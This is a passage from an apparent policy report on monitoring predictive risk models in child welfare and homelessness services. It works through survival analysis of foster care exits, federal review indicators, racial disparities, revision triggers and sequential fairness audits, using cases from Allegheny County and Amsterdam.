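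In a long-established system with a steady number of entries, the two kinds of cohort produce similar results because everyone leaves eventually. When entries fall, the bias can reverse because the leavers include many children from earlier, larger cohorts. National entries fell from 216,450 in 2020 to 175,008 in 2025, so the average stay of recent leavers probably overstates how long a new entrant will stay in care.

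### Unfinished stays and competing exits

When an analyst follows children from their entry into care, some will still be in care when the analyst does the calculation. Statisticians call these stays *censored*. Chapin Hall's *Recipe* explains that such a child might leave the next day or in two years. Leaving these children out makes exits look faster than they are, and counting them as children who stayed makes exits look slower. A survival curve avoids both errors by including each child for as long as the records cover that child.

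In this hypothetical example, 100 children from each of two groups enter care. Twenty in each group entered so recently that the records cover only their first year.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Entered care | 100 | 100 |
| Returned home in year 1 | 40 | 40 |
| In care after year 1, with no later records yet | 20 | 20 |
| In care after year 1, with records for year 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Returned home in year 2 | 8 | 4 |
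| Left by adoption in year 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Reached adulthood in care in year 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Still in care after year 2 | 24 | 30 |

For each year *j*, let *n*(*j*) be the number of children in care at the start whom the records follow through the year, and *d*(*j*) the number who leave during it. The exit rate for that year is *d*(*j*) ÷ *n*(*j*). The share of entrants still in care after *t* years is

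*S*(*t*) = [1 − *d*(1) ÷ *n*(1)] × [1 − *d*(2) ÷ *n*(2)] × … × [1 − *d*(*t*) ÷ *n*(*t*)]

For group A, *S*(2) is (1 − 40/100) × (1 − 16/40), or 36 percent. For group B, it is (1 − 40/100) × (1 − 10/40), or 45 percent. These are Kaplan–Meier estimates, and plotting *S* against time gives the survival curve.

The groups look identical at 12 months, and a gap appears only in the second year. An exit cohort, which counts only children who have left care, would wrongly suggest that group B leaves faster. Of the children who left, 71 percent in group A (40 of 56) did so within a year, compared with 80 percent in group B (40 of 50). Group B's percentage is higher because more of its slow cases are still in care and so are not counted.

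The curve combines all kinds of exit, but a child who goes home can no longer leave care by adoption, so the exits compete. The *cumulative incidence* of one kind of exit, *k*, is the share of entrants who have left in that way by time *t*. For each year, the analyst multiplies the share still in care at the start by the rate of that kind of exit, then adds up the years:

*F*(*k*, *t*) = *S*(0) × *d*(*k*, 1) ÷ *n*(1) + *S*(1) × *d*(*k*, 2) ÷ *n*(2) + … + *S*(*t* − 1) × *d*(*k*, *t*) ÷ *n*(*t*)

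Here *S*(0) is 1, since everyone starts in care, and *d*(*k*, *j*) is the number who leave in way *k* during year *j*. Nobody in group A is adopted in year 1, and year 2 adds 0.6 × 8/40, or 12 percent.

| Outcome within two years | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Returned home | 52% | 46% |
| Left by adoption | 12% | 6% |
| Reached adulthood in care | 0% | 3% |
| Still in care | 36% | 45% |

Each column adds up to 100 percent. A common mistake is to draw a separate survival curve for adoption and treat the children who went home as if they were still in care awaiting adoption. In group A, where 40 children went home, that would put adoptions at 20 percent instead of 12.

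The method assumes that children with unfinished stays will leave at the same rate as the others. Most unfinished stays belong to the newest entrants, and for them the assumption is both weakest and most needed by a monitor. If the county revised its model last year, the newest entrants are a different mix of children from those whose second year is already on record.

Curves from small groups are also noisy. The 9-point difference in the share still in care is only a little larger than its standard error of about 8 points, so chance could explain it. With ten times as many children, the same difference would be nearly four times its standard error.

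Researchers often use the Cox model to account for age and other characteristics. It multiplies a baseline exit rate by *e* raised to the power (*b* × *Group* + *c* × *Age*), where *Group* is 1 for group B and 0 for group A. If *b* is −0.22, children in group B leave at 80 percent of the rate of children of the same age in group A, at every point in the stay. Guo and Wells (2003), in *Research on timing of foster care outcomes*, drew attention to a problem with this model when cases are related. Siblings often go home on the same day, for example, and one child may have several stays. Analysts who treat these stays as independent will usually overstate the certainty of their results.

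### The federal reviews

The United States already has a national system of outcome indicators for foster care. Since 2001, ACF has assessed every state through the Child and Family Services Reviews, which combine statewide data with reviews of individual cases. Seven data indicators cover safety and permanency. The table shows the most relevant ones alongside ACF's fixed benchmark, called "national performance", which is based on data from October 2018 to September 2021. The last column is calculated from the combined latest counts for the states with usable data.

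| Indicator | Benchmark | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Permanency within 12 months, of children entering care | 35.2% | 34.7% |
| Re-entry within 12 months, of children leaving to permanency other than adoption | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| Moves between placements per 1,000 days, for children who entered during the year | 4.48 | 5.12 |

Placement stability has worsened most, with about 14 percent more moves per day in care than in the benchmark period. Neither of the other rates would show that a child who left on time and did not come back had passed through five homes. ACF also measures the share of children who reach permanency within the next year among those who have been in care for 12 to 23 months (the benchmark is 43.8 percent) and for 24 months or more (37.3 percent). These measures show whether an agency has stopped making progress on its long-running cases.

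The early reviews could not follow children from entry to exit because the federal data consisted of snapshots taken every six months. *Can AFCARS Be Rescued?* (2008) attributes Illinois's poor rating to this limitation. ACF put Illinois on a watch list of 16 states that failed all seven national standards, although the paper considers the state's record solid.

Before comparing states with the benchmark, ACF applies a *risk adjustment* for some factors that states can hardly control. In its example, 1,200 children enter care in State A and 405 of them, or 33.8 percent, reach permanency within a year. If State A has unusually many young children, who tend to leave care more slowly in the first year, its adjusted figure is 42.2 percent, which is better than the nation's. If it has unusually many older children, the adjusted figure is 30.1 percent, which is worse. Treated as a simple ratio,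 the first adjustment implies that about 28 percent of the same children would have reached permanency within a year in a typical state.

Age has the opposite effect on the kind of exit. Child Trends' *Rates of Permanency Remain Low Among Older Youth in Foster Care* (2025) reports that, among children who left care in 2023, 98 percent of those aged 13 and under exited to permanency, compared with 62 percent of those aged 14 to 21. An adjustment that suits one indicator may therefore be wrong for another.

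A state that falls short on any of the reviews' seven outcomes or seven "systemic factors", such as staff training, must carry out an improvement plan. ACF can withhold federal money if the state does not implement the plan or misses its goals. Abbott, Rendon and Burnszynski (2025), in *No States Have Ever Passed the Child and Family Services Reviews*, found that every state needed a plan after each of the three completed rounds. No state has ever passed the outcome on permanency and stability. States met an average of 5.4 of the 14 requirements in the first round and 2.8 in the third. The researchers, who work for the federal health department, suggest that the reviews may be measuring the wrong things. Because no state has passed, the overall result cannot separate good systems from bad ones, though the state-by-state indicators do show large differences.

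ACF's *Child and Family Services Review Technical Bulletin #14* (2025) announced a pilot in which participating states no longer have to meet goals on the data indicators. They instead work towards having at least one licensed foster home for every child in care. All 50 states had joined by July 2026, according to ACF's *50 States Join A Home for Every Child* (2026), which reported 57 homes per 100 children nationally. States lose money only if they fail to carry out the agreed plan.

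The new ratio is a poor substitute for exit measures because it rises whenever children leave care, whether they go to safe homes or return to care a month later. States also report four "chaser measures", which are family connections, the use of group care, recent maltreatment history and home disruptions, according to ACF's *Child and Family Services Reviews Update* (2026). None of them covers time to exit or re-entry. *A Home for Every Child*, on the blog Child Welfare Monitor, calls the approach an inadequate framework for assessing states. ACF still calculates the old indicators and has promised to publish them all, but they describe whole states and are not broken down by race, so a county cannot rely on them to learn how its model affects exits. Pennsylvania, where the AFST operates, has no current federal figure for permanency, re-entry or placement stability because of problems with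 its data.

### Exits by race

The Children's Bureau's release breaks some figures down by race. The first two columns below give rates per 1,000 children in the population in the year to September 2025, and the last two give shares of the children who left care.

| Group | Entered care | In care on 30 September | Implied average stay (years) | Left by adoption | Left to a guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
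| Black | 3.87 | 7.35 | 1.9 | 21.4% | 11.8% |
| White | 2.04 | 3.50 | 1.7 | 28.2% | 9.7% |
| Hispanic | 1.74 | 3.06 | 1.8 | 24.5% | 9.7% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 6.81 | 13.36 | 2.0 | 18.8% | 19.2% |
| Two or more races | 4.27 | 7.81 | 1.8 | 28.4% | 10.6% |

The third column uses the rule that, in a steady system, the number of people in it equals the number who enter each year multiplied by their average stay. National entries have hardly changed since 2023, so the rule should give roughly correct figures.

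Black children entered care at 1.90 times the white rate and were in care at 2.10 times the white rate. Dividing the second ratio by the first gives 1.11, the ratio of Black to white children's average stays. Most of the disparity therefore exists by the time children enter care, and longer stays increase it by about a tenth. For American Indian and Alaska Native children, the ratio to the white rate rises from 3.3 at entry to 3.8 in care.

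Among children who left care, Black children were less likely than white children to leave by adoption and somewhat more likely to go to a guardian. These shares cover only children who left, so they do not measure a Black child's chance of adoption on entering care. The release also counts only a child's last stay in each year. If a child goes home in November, comes back in January and leaves again in June, only the second stay appears.

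### How a better decision can lower the exit rate

Staff, investigators and judges select which children enter care. A tool that changes which children they select will change the exit rate even if nothing changes for any child in care.

Suppose that before a county introduces a tool, 100 children enter care each year. Sixty are simple cases, of whom 80 percent leave within a year, and 40 are complex cases, of whom 25 percent leave within a year. In total, 48 + 10 = 58 children, or 58 percent, leave within a year. The tool then helps staff find support at home for 40 of the simple cases, so those children never enter care. Of the 20 simple and 40 complex cases that remain, 16 + 10 = 26 leave within a year. The rate has fallen to 43 percent, although no child stays longer. If this happened in group A but not in group B, the agency would see a new gap of 15 points and might blame the tool for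 slowing group A's exits, when it had actually kept 40 children out of care.

The reverse is more worrying, because needless removals of one group's children would look like good performance. If a tool led staff to remove 40 more children with simple cases, 90 of 140 would leave care within a year, raising the rate to 64 percent.

Adjusting for *case mix* removes the effect of changes in the mix of cases. In direct standardisation, the analyst applies each period's exit rates to one fixed mix. With the original mix, the rate after the tool is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 25 = 58 percent, the same as before. In indirect standardisation, the analyst divides the actual number of exits by the number expected from the old rates and the new mix. The result is 26 ÷ 26 = 1, which again shows no change.

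This adjustment works only if the categories capture what makes a case simple. Suppose the 40 children whom the tool kept at home were the easiest of the 60 simple cases, and all of them would have left care within a year. Then only 8 of the remaining 20 simple cases leave within a year, which is 40 percent. The standardised rate falls to 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 25 = 34 percent, so the tool appears to have done serious harm even after adjustment, although again no child has stayed in care longer.

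A county can also adjust for too much. If staff place one group's children in group homes more often, adjusting for the type of placement removes part of the difference that the county wants to find. Adjusting for the model's own score raises the same problem here as it does for referral rates. Age at entry and the original allegation are safer to adjust for, because the agency does not decide them after the child enters care.

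A better check uses a denominator that the tool cannot affect, such as the number of children reported. Suppose the 100 entrants came from 1,000 reported children. Before the tool, 42 of every 1,000 reported children were in care a year after entering. Afterwards, the number is 34 if the 40 children whom the tool kept at home were typical simple cases, and still 42 if they were the easiest ones, so the tool does not appear to have done harm in either case. Total days in care per 1,000 reported children would fall in both cases, because 40 fewer children enter care. An agency should publish a figure like this for each group, next to the exit rate and the number of entries. It should also count later harm among the children who stayed at home, because a tool could reduce days in care by missing children in danger.

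A change in exits from care may have nothing to do with the model, even after proper adjustment. In Allegheny County, staff use the score only when deciding whether to investigate. A child's return home depends on later decisions by caseworkers and judges, and on whether the parents can get what the court requires. Nationally, a caretaker's drug use contributed to 29 percent of entries into care in 2025, inadequate housing to 10 percent and homelessness to 4 percent. A waiting list for addiction treatment or a shortage of affordable flats can keep a child in care for months. If those shortages are worse in the neighbourhoods where one group lives, that group's children will stay in care longer, however well the tool works.

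Adoptions take even longer. Among children who left by adoption in 2025, 71 percent had been in care for more than two years, and the legal process and the supply of adoptive families both affect the wait. Children who entered through abuse reports can serve as a comparison group, as they did for removals, because they face the same courts and services. But they may need different services than neglected children do, so the comparison is useful mainly for spotting county-wide changes.

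### Housing the homeless in Allegheny County

Homelessness services have the same two long-run outcomes. A good exit is a move into stable housing, and a return is a new contact with shelters or other homelessness services within a set time. The two can conflict, since moving people out of shelters quickly can mean placing them in flats they cannot keep, which leads to more returns.

Allegheny County also uses a predictive model, the Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA), to help decide who gets priority for supportive housing, so people want to be referred. In August 2020, the AHA replaced an interview called the VI-SPDAT, which other researchers had criticised as racially biased. A 2018 county analysis also found that VI-SPDAT scores did not significantly predict returns to homelessness services.

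The AHA gives each person a score from 1 to 10 by combining the results of three models (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024, *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*). The models use county records to estimate the person's chance, over the next 12 months, of a jail stay, a publicly funded hospital stay for mental health or addiction, and four or more publicly funded emergency visits. None of these outcomes is about housing, so even a perfectly accurate score would not show who is likely to find a home and keep it.

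Staff must also use a short questionnaire, the Alt-AHA, for people who have had a usable county record for less than 90 days, have recently moved to the county, have not lived there consistently or are fleeing domestic violence. The higher of the two scores sets the person's priority.

The study examined whether each of 6,542 assessments of single adults from January 2018 to March 2022 led to enrolment with a housing provider. Its authors include Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the development of the AHA, and Alexandra Chouldechova, who commented on the AHA's methods.

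| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Average VI-SPDAT score before the change (1 to 16) | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Average AHA score after the change (1 to 10) | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Enrolled, before | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| Enrolled, after | 19.5% | 23.3% |
| Staff also used the Alt-AHA | 11.8% | 24.5% |
| Enrolled, among those with an Alt-AHA | 15.4% | 30.0% |

The switch to the AHA changed who got help. AHA scores calculated afterwards for the period before the switch were unrelated to enrolment after accounting for eligibility. After the switch, each extra point multiplied the odds of enrolment by about 1.35. Black clients also no longer scored lower than white clients. Yet the gap in enrolment went from 3.1 to 3.8 percentage points, and Cheng and colleagues found no evidence that the AHA had reduced it.

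Much of the remaining gap comes from the Alt-AHA questionnaire, which white clients were twice as likely to take, mainly because the county held poorer records on them. Among people assessed with the AHA alone, about 21 percent of white clients and 20 percent of Black clients enrolled, as calculated from the enrolment rates and the shares of clients who took the questionnaire. Because the higher score counts, taking the questionnaire as well can raise a person's priority but never lower it. The two scores were also practically unrelated, so many people with a low AHA score got a much higher one from the questionnaire.

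That rule may be reasonable, because a model that relies on public records will underrate people who have few. White clients were also more often chronically homeless or disabled, which affects eligibility for some programmes. Among the 399 people who took the Alt-AHA, the racial difference barely changed in size after the researchers accounted for such factors, but it was no longer statistically significant. The pandemic is another complication, because the county changed its housing programmes in 2020 to reduce the number of people without shelter.

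A client can be enrolled and getting help from a caseworker without having moved into a home, so the study does not show whether the AHA led to more stable housing or fewer returns for either group. Finding out would mean following everyone from the date of assessment. The competing outcomes would include a move into stable housing and removal from the waiting list. Staff take people off the list if they cannot reach them for an update every 45 days, unless those people are in a shelter or an outreach programme. Treating people removed this way as ordinary unfinished waits would assume that they find housing at the same rate as people who stay in touch, which is unlikely. If staff lose contact with one group more often, that group's housing rate would look better than it is.

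Returns are just as hard to count, because someone who sleeps in a car or moves to another county never appears in Allegheny's records. The county would have to check other records, such as those from emergency rooms and jails, before treating the lack of a recorded return as a success. It may also have to choose between fairness and fewer returns. Cheng and colleagues cite research by Kube, Das and Fowler in which adding fairness constraints to the allocation of homelessness services could increase the rate at which people returned.

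## What should set off a revision of the model, and what should be revised?

Long-run outcomes come too late to be an agency's only warning. The AFST predicts removal within two years, so Allegheny County could not know the full outcomes for the tool's first month, August 2016, until August 2018. A new version replaced the model three months later. The two-year window for reports from the old version's final week ended in November 2020, and by then the county had launched two newer versions and widened a default rule.

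An agency therefore also needs measures that can show a change within weeks, and a rule for how large a change requires action. Such a rule, written before the results come in, is called a *trigger*. It can require the agency to investigate the tool, revise it or suspend it.

### Fast signals and slow ones

| Measure, for each group | When the figure is complete | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Override rates, in each direction | End of the month | Does not show whether staff were right |
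| Ratio of referral rates | End of the month | Does not show whether need differed |
| New report after a screen-out | 2 months after the decision | Depends on who calls the hotline |
| Removal after a screen-out | 6 months after the decision | Rare |
| Exit within a year of entering care | 12 months after entry | Depends on courts and services |
| Re-entry within a year of exit | Up to 24 months after entry | Rare, and depends on new reports |

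Fast measures can show that decisions have changed but rarely whether the change did harm, while slow measures can show harm but rarely whether decisions have changed. It therefore makes sense to open an inquiry when a fast measure signals a problem, and to take larger steps, such as withdrawing the tool, only when the inquiry or a slower outcome confirms it. An obvious danger, such as software that shows wrong scores, is an exception, and nobody should wait for removals to rise before acting on it.

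### Writing the trigger in advance

A usable trigger specifies a measure, a group, a threshold, a duration and a person who must act. A county might write: "If, over any 12 months, staff screen in reports about children of any racial group at more than 1.25 times the rate for white children in the same score band, and the 95 percent interval for that ratio excludes 1, the head of analysis must report the cause to the director within 60 days."

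The measure needs the most care, because the size of a change depends on the baseline. Under the later high-risk default, Allegheny's staff accepted 82 percent of default screen-ins. The county could report that as a rise of 21 points from the 61 percent in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), or as a change of 3 points from the highest published figure for the tool's early years.

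It is easy to set the limit that triggers a revision too high. If the true ratio of referral rates is exactly 1.25, the estimate will exceed 1.25 only about half the time, however many cases the agency collects. An agency that will not tolerate a ratio of 1.25 has to set its limit below that. It should also set a minimum ratio, because a group's referral rate can fall when staff start to overlook children in danger.

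A trigger is binding only if it comes with a named person and a deadline. The DWP has committed to retraining its advances model if performance "drops significantly", but it does not specify how large the drop must be, over what period, or how soon it would retrain the model. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services attributes past changes in its default rules to leadership, input from frontline staff and its own analyses. Those are sensible sources, but families cannot tell from them what result would have obliged the county to make a change.

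### How many cases a signal needs

Suppose staff have been referring 30 percent of reports about each of two groups, and the rate for one group rises to 37.5 percent. The ratio is now 1.25. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the agency needs about this many cases in each group:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

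Here *p* and *q* are the two rates, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. The formula gives 620 cases per group. An agency that handles 50 reports a month about the smaller group will need a little over a year to reach that number.

Suppose the agency tracks missed children instead, and the miss rate for one group rises from 3 to 3.75 percent. The ratio is again 1.25, but the formula gives about 9,100 cases per group, or 15 years at 50 a month. The number rises because the formula divides by the square of the difference in percentage points, which is a tenth as large here.

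Changes are much quicker to detect in larger groups. Before the AFST, Allegheny's neglect reports covered about 700 white children and 780 Black children a month, based on counts in Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince. At that volume, the first change would take under a month to detect and the second about 13 months. Both figures are optimistic, because siblings on the same report share one decision and aren't separate evidence. For a group with 50 children a month, even a large county has no good way to base a trigger on missed children alone. It has to pool years of data, review a sample of screened-out cases or use a more common outcome.

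### Looking every month

Agencies tend to test too often, which makes false alarms likely. If nothing has changed and an analyst runs an independent test each month at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent. Testing five groups separately each month makes 60 tests and raises the chance to about 95 percent. Adding each month's data to the earlier months lowers the risk because the tests then overlap, but 12 such tests still have about a one in five chance of producing a false alarm.

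Monthly tests also often miss real changes. With 50 cases in each group, a test has about a one-in-eight chance of detecting the rise from 30 to 37.5 percent in any given month. The analyst therefore gets many false alarms and few true ones, and eventually stops reading them.

Manufacturers solved a version of this problem with the *control chart*. The analyst draws a centre line at the usual rate and limits three standard errors either side, and investigates only the points outside the limits. For a rate of 30 percent and 50 cases a month, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 50), or 6.5 points, which puts the limits at about 10.6 and 49.4 percent. A false alarm occurs roughly once in 25 to 30 years. But if the true rate rises to 37.5 percent, the monthly rate will exceed the upper limit only about one month in 20. A chart of the gap between two groups of this size is even less sensitive,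 because its limits lie 27.5 points either side of zero.

A *cumulative sum chart* finds small lasting shifts faster because it adds up the evidence from month to month. To look for a rise in the referral rate from 30 to 37.5 percent, the analyst adds ln(0.375 ÷ 0.30), or 0.223, for every referral and ln(0.625 ÷ 0.70), or −0.113, for every non-referral. The analyst resets the total to zero whenever it falls below zero and investigates when it passes a limit, here 4.

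| Month | Referrals out of 50 | Rate | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 28% | 0 |
| 2 | 19 | 38% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 20 | 40% | 1.79 |
| 4 | 16 | 32% | 1.51 |
| 5 | 21 | 42% | 2.91 |
| 6 | 20 | 40% | 3.97 |
| 7 | 18 | 36% | 4.36 |

No single month comes near the control chart's upper limit, but the total passes its limit of 4 in month 7. With this limit, a true rise to 37.5 percent takes about 250 cases, or five months, to detect on average, and false alarms come roughly once in nine years. Detection is this fast partly because the method treats the old rate of 30 percent as known, which is safe only if the agency has a long and stable record. Each chart follows one group, so if a new law raises everyone's rate, every group's chart will cross its limit at about the same time, which is a useful clue to the cause.

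### Tests that stay valid at every look

*Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) uses coin tosses to distinguish two guarantees for a monitor that gives an interval for the coin's bias after every toss. With a *pointwise* monitor, the interval after any given toss has a 95 percent probability of containing the true bias, but if the monitor runs forever, at least one interval will almost surely miss it. With a *uniform* monitor, there is a 95 percent probability that every interval contains the true bias. An agency that may act on any month's figure needs the uniform kind.

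An analyst can build a crude version of such an interval by hand by dividing the 5 percent risk among the looks, with a smaller share for each one: 5% ÷ (1 × 2) at the first, 5% ÷ (2 × 3) at the second, 5% ÷ (3 × 4) at the third and so on. The shares never add up to more than 5 percent, however long the monitoring lasts. By the twelfth monthly look the share is 0.03 percent, so the interval has to extend 3.6 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96. In the example with 50 cases a month, the margin on the gap after a year would be about 9.8 points instead of 5.3. A 7.5-point gap would then count as a finding for someone who looked once, at the end of the year, but not yet for someone who had looked every month.

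More refined methods provide the same guarantee more efficiently. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) built monitors of both kinds that update an estimate and its error margin after each decision. Each update took less than a millisecond in simulations of bank loans and college admissions, so computing time is not an obstacle. It is harder to meet the method's assumption that the monitored system does not change, because a screening office changes when it gets new staff and new rules.

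Cano and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about how a process may change, no monitor can give reliable information about its long-run future. A coin that has always come up tails may switch to heads tomorrow. They also prove that a running average moves by at most 1 ÷ *t* at step *t*, so it responds less to new cases as it ages. After 3,000 cases at 30 percent, a full year of 600 cases at 37.5 percent raises the all-time average only to 31.25 percent. If an agency publishes only a single figure "since launch", a new problem will barely show in it. Rolling 12-month figures or a cumulative sum chart avoid this.

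A regulator may also want to know whether a gap exceeds some tolerance, not whether it differs from zero. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, test for this after every decision. The auditor finds the best-fitting pair of group rates with a gap above the tolerance and the best-fitting pair with a gap within it. If the data are at least 16 times as likely under the first pair, the auditor stops and reports a violation. If they are about five times as likely under the second, the auditor stops and reports compliance. Otherwise the auditor looks at another decision. If the budget runs out first, the audit is inconclusive.

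Pitsiorlas and colleagues tested this audit on models that predict whether someone earns over $50,000, comparing men and women, with a tolerance of 5 points and up to 4,000 decisions in each of 20 runs. When the true gap was 17.2 points, the audit needed 191 decisions on average and was correct in every run. When the gap was 9.2 points, it needed 2,349, and 5 of the 20 runs were inconclusive. In a comparison of how often the model recognised high earners, where the gap was 7.5 points, 16 of the 20 runs were inconclusive. A single test on all the available cases gave the correct result for all three gaps in every run. Pitsiorlas and colleagues do not claim exact error rates for their stopping limits, and the income data are far tidier than a hotline's.

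Wherever this method is used, it will need many more cases to detect a violation when the gap is close to the tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 5 points and the observed referral rates stay at 38 and 28 percent. The evidence of a violation becomes strong enough after roughly 970 cases per group. If the gap is 7 points instead of 10, it takes about 6,000. A trigger should therefore specify what happens if the result is still inconclusive by a set date. Otherwise the model will in practice stay in use without revision.

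### Early outcomes as stand-ins for late ones

An agency that would have to wait years for an outcome will want to use one it can see sooner. Suppose that in past data, 20 percent of children who were reported again within two months eventually entered care, compared with 5 percent of the others. If the share of group A's children who are reported again within two months falls from 30 to 20 percent, the expected share entering care falls from 9.5 to 8 percent, and the agency could announce an improvement almost at once.

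The forecast holds only if the link between the two outcomes stays the same. If schools closed and teachers stopped calling in concerns, new reports would fall even though children were in no less danger. A tool can also break the link by changing who gets investigated and what help they receive.

In Allegheny, the adjusted share of children who had another screened-in report after an investigated neglect report rose from 18.7 percent before the tool to 22.5 percent in the later period, but removals within 180 days fell from 8.0 to 5.3 percent. The rise in screened-in reports would therefore have been a misleading early warning of removals. It was most likely caused by a July 2019 rule that staff must investigate new reports about families with an open case. Before the tool, staff screened out most of those reports.

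The first AFST contained a removal model, which predicted whether a child would be removed, and a re-report model, which predicted whether a screened-out child would be the subject of a new report within two years. Staff saw whichever score was higher. Allegheny County's methodology report for the second version explains why the developers dropped the re-report model. A high score could reflect a custody dispute in which people repeatedly reported the same thing. Reporting is also the most racially unequal step in the process, so the model over-represented Black children. Screeners did not think its high-scoring cases looked in need of investigation, and a comparison with hospital injury records suggested that it added nothing to the removal model.

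Before relying on an early outcome, an agency can use older cohorts whose late outcomes are known to check, group by group, whether the early gap would have predicted the late one. It has to repeat the check whenever the rules change. I would not end an inquiry into a gap based on an early outcome alone, because a measure that depends on callers can improve for reasons unrelated to children.

### Finding the cause before choosing the fix

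Retraining the model is often the first response to a trigger, but it can correct only faults in the weights, because all it does is fit new weights to newer data.

| Cause of the gap | Where it appears in the records | Fix | Does retraining help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased scores | Groups with the same score differ in later harm | New target outcome or inputs | Yes, with the new target or inputs |
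| Biased overrides | Groups with the same score get different decisions | Guidance, explanation, review of overrides | No |
| A default set at the wrong level | The gap sits where the default applies, and staff follow it | Move or remove the default | No |
| A changed caseload | Rates within score bands are steady, but the mix of cases has moved | Often nothing, or repaired inputs | Sometimes |
| Unequal services after referral | Referrals are alike, but exits or re-entries differ | More or better services | No |

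The first step is to separate the part of the change due to the caseload from the part due to decisions. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince published enough data to do this for Allegheny. They sorted children into five score categories, from the low-risk default to the high-risk default. Among children with a category, the screen-in rate rose from 45.4 percent before the tool to 51.8 percent in the period from October 2019. If staff had kept their old rate in each category, the rate for the later, higher-scoring caseload would have been 46.7 percent. The caseload therefore accounts for 1.3 of the 6.3 points, and changes in decisions account for the other 5.

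The second step is to find where the decisions changed. The high-risk default category raised the overall rate by 8.4 points, while the other four categories together lowered it by 3.4. An agency worried about the rise should look at the default before the weights. Retraining the model would somewhat change which families are in the top category, but staff would still investigate about four in five of them.

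Even that diagnosis requires a list of rule changes. The July 2019 rule removed the staff's discretion over families with an open case, who are probably concentrated in the top category. The list would also include the truancy notices. Early in 2019, hundreds of notices of court hearings for truancy suddenly began to reach the intake office. Staff at first screened in almost all of them, then began screening them out, and by the summer the notices had essentially stopped. A monthly chart of referral rates could well have crossed both its upper and lower limits. Retraining on those months would have fitted the model to a clerical episode. The county instead created a marker so that analysts could exclude the notices.

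Some changes in the caseload warrant a new model. By 2018, the public benefit records and behavioural health classifications used by the AFST no longer matched those its developers had used. The second version dropped the benefit data and most of the behavioural health fields. It added birth records and the allegation itself, which screeners had always relied on but the first model did not include.

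If the gap lies in overrides, the reasons for them matter more than the rate. Since the second version of the AFST, Allegheny's supervisors have had to justify an override of the high-risk default in writing, and an agency can compare such notes across groups to see whether staff accept an excuse from one kind of family but not another. Poor explanation of the score can also contribute, because screeners who have to guess how it works may guess differently about different families. The county department's 2024 summary describes interviews by Kawakami and colleagues in which screeners did not know what data the AFST used or how it weighted them, and some reran it with slightly different data to work it out.

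Disparities caused by unequal services, such as longer waits for addiction treatment where one group lives, are the easiest to mistake for a fault in the tool, but changing a hotline model will not shorten those waits.

### What Allegheny revised

Most of the county's own revisions were not retraining.

| Date | Change | Kind of fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Data-entry specialists join the intake office, partly to stop delays from making the score irrelevant | Staffing |
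| November 2018 | Second version drops the new-report model and changes the inputs | Target and inputs |
| November 2018 | High-risk default takes its new form; a low-risk default follows | Default rule |
| July 2019 | New weights and data fields, with allowance for late-arriving records | Retraining |
| October 2019 | Low-risk default widens to cover higher scores and younger children | Default rule |

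According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), findings from the outside impact evaluation helped prompt the model's second version. Monitoring should work roughly this way, though making several changes at once made it hard to learn what effect each one had.

The developers also tested the second version for biased scores, using records from the hospital that most of the county's children attend. Among non-Black children, the odds of a hospital visit for injury were 1.89 times as high for those labeled high-risk as for those who weren't. Among Black children, the ratio was only 1.41, so the score separated injured from uninjured children less sharply. This is a warning sign of miscalibration but doesn't prove it, because an odds ratio also depends on the children below the high-risk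 threshold. Lower-scoring Black children may have had more injuries than lower-scoring children of other races.

As a check, the developers looked at whether high scores were linked to cancer, which neglect does not cause. They found no strong link overall and took this as a sign that the tool picks out abuse-related risk. But for non-Black children the odds ratio was 1.68, which was statistically significant. Something other than maltreatment, perhaps differences in how families use that hospital, may link high scores to hospital visits. If so, it could also explain part of the racial difference in the injury figures.

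A trigger would have been useful here. The developers compared accuracy by race when they chose the model and reported an area under the curve of 0.744 for Black children and 0.774 for the others. They did not specify in their report how large the difference would have to be for the county to refuse to launch.

### Smart Check and a correction that did not hold

Amsterdam's Smart Check was a model for selecting welfare applications that needed further investigation. According to its entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, it used 15 data points and was trained on historical data. The city expected it to choose cases better than a staff member, and reported that it treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, such as age, country of birth and nationality.

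The city revised the model after testing revealed bias, but in the live pilot with real applicants it was still biased, including against women. The city then scrapped it, according to a Rainforest Journalism Fund summary of the joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. MIT Technology Review (2025) reports that the system was neither fair nor effective in the pilot.

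Correcting a model's bias against one group can shift the burden of investigation to another. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 applicants, 60 of them foreign nationals. The city adjusts the model so that it flags only 40 foreign nationals, but still investigates 100 people. The other 20 flags go to the next applicants in the ranking. If those are mostly women, the correction creates a bias against women that a test of nationality would not detect. Whether or not this happened in Amsterdam, the possibility is a reason to recheck every group on new cases after a correction.

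Amsterdam was right to run a limited pilot first and to state beforehand that it would decide at the end whether the new way of working was better for residents. Stopping a pilot is much easier than withdrawing a tool that 80 decisions a day already depend on.

### Oregon and a tool that ended for another reason

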